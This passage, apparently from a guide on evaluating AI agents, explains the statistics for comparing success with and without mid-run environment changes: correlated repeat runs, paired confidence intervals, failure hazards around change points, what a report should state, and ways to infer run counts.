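and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In 150 pairs with B = 21 and C = 6, it is 8.3. The tester can check the whole procedure by comparing two batches of runs without a change, which should show no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind on two samples from the same model.

### Repeated runs of one task

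The sample sizes above assume that runs, or pairs of runs, are independent. Repeats of one task aren't, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. If each task has m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 tasks, six runs of each and a correlation of 0.4, 300 runs are worth 100. A success rate of 80% then has an interval of 8 points either way instead of 4.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one that papers usually report.

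The simplest way to compare an agent's success with and without the changes is to calculate the difference for each task and treat the tasks as the sample. Suppose success falls by an average of 10 percentage points over 50 tasks, and the falls have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25/√50, or about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. Repeating the same tasks more times would reduce some of this uncertainty, but only adding tasks would reduce the part that comes from changes hurting some tasks more than others.

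Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent over the 500 tasks, or 4,500 attempts. These repeated passes account only for the agent's randomness on those tasks, so the result could differ on another set of tasks.

Schedules should be chosen as carefully as tasks. A tester who uses only five schedules in 300 runs has tested five patterns of change and can't conclude much about others. If the aim is to measure reliability across changes, each pair of runs should have its own schedule, except for a few schedules that are repeated to measure consistency.

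### Failures before and after the change

An overall success rate doesn't show when runs fail. To find out, the tester can line up the runs at their change points and calculate the hazard for each stretch of steps, which is the share of runs still going at the start of the stretch that fail during it. A control run has no change point, so the tester uses the one from its paired run.

| Steps from the change | Runs still going | Failures | Share failing | Share failing in control runs |
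|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 before | 200 | 8 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 to 20 after | 190 | 38 | 20% | 5% |
| 21 to 40 after | 150 | 9 | 6% | 4% |
| 41 to 60 after | 120 | 5 | 4% | 4% |

The second column falls faster than failures alone would explain because runs that finish successfully also leave the count. In this example, nearly all the harm comes within 20 steps. If the share had stayed at 10%, that would probably mean the agent was working from false information it never corrected.

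The hazard may fall even if the agent hasn't recovered, because the remaining runs may be on easier tasks. Comparing them with control runs on the same tasks helps to check this. The tester also has to record each failure at the time of the mistake that caused it, because a grader that checks only the final state would place every failure at the end of the run and hide the peak after the change.

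### What to report

A report should identify the model, harness, grader and test date, and state the numbers of tasks, schedules and runs separately. The table lists the other items a report needs, with a common sign of weakness for each.

| Item | What the report should state | Sign of a weak report |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | What changed, by how much, how often, and how the tester chose the times | Only a label such as "dynamic environment" |
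| Trigger | Clock, step or state, and how many runs reached the change | No check that the change happened |
| Announcement | The exact message to the agent, or that there was none | One average for silent and announced changes |
| Control runs | Results without a change, with the new rules from the start, and with a sham change | A drop from a score on other tasks |
| Reference policy | Which policy the agent's reward is compared with, and what that policy knows | "Regret" with no reference |
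| Delay and false alarms | Share of changes noticed within set limits, and false alarms per run | An average delay that leaves out missed changes |
| Recovery | Recovery time, the gap that counts as recovered, and the share of runs that never got there | Only a smooth average curve |
| Worst cases | The kind of change with the lowest success, and every irreversible mistake | Only averages |
| Cost | Money, time and tool calls per run, including failed runs | Cost of successful runs only |

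A schedule can look like an agent's weak point by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every schedule, and the tester runs each of 20 schedules five times. There is a 70% chance that at least one schedule will show a success rate of 40% or less. Before calling a schedule the agent's weak point, the tester should run it again and report only the new runs.

The main result can fit in a few sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "We ran 300 tasks in pairs, each with its own schedule. Success was 80% without a change and 68% with a silent price rise, a fall of 12 points (95% interval 7 to 17). The agent detected 61% of the rises within 30 steps and raised a false alarm in 9% of control runs. It paid an outdated price 14 times, and each run cost $2.10."

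Readers can check most rankings quickly using the number of runs, n. The 95% confidence interval around a success rate extends at most about 100/√n percentage points either way, which is 14 points for 50 runs, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. If the runs are repeats of a few tasks, it is safer to use the number of tasks as n. When two agents' success rates differ by less than this margin and the report doesn't include a paired comparison, their order could easily be due to chance.

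Some reports don't give the number of runs, but readers can sometimes infer it from the percentages. Every win rate in the grid game is an even number because each win in 50 games adds two percentage points. If all the scores in a chart are multiples of 20%, each point probably comes from five runs.
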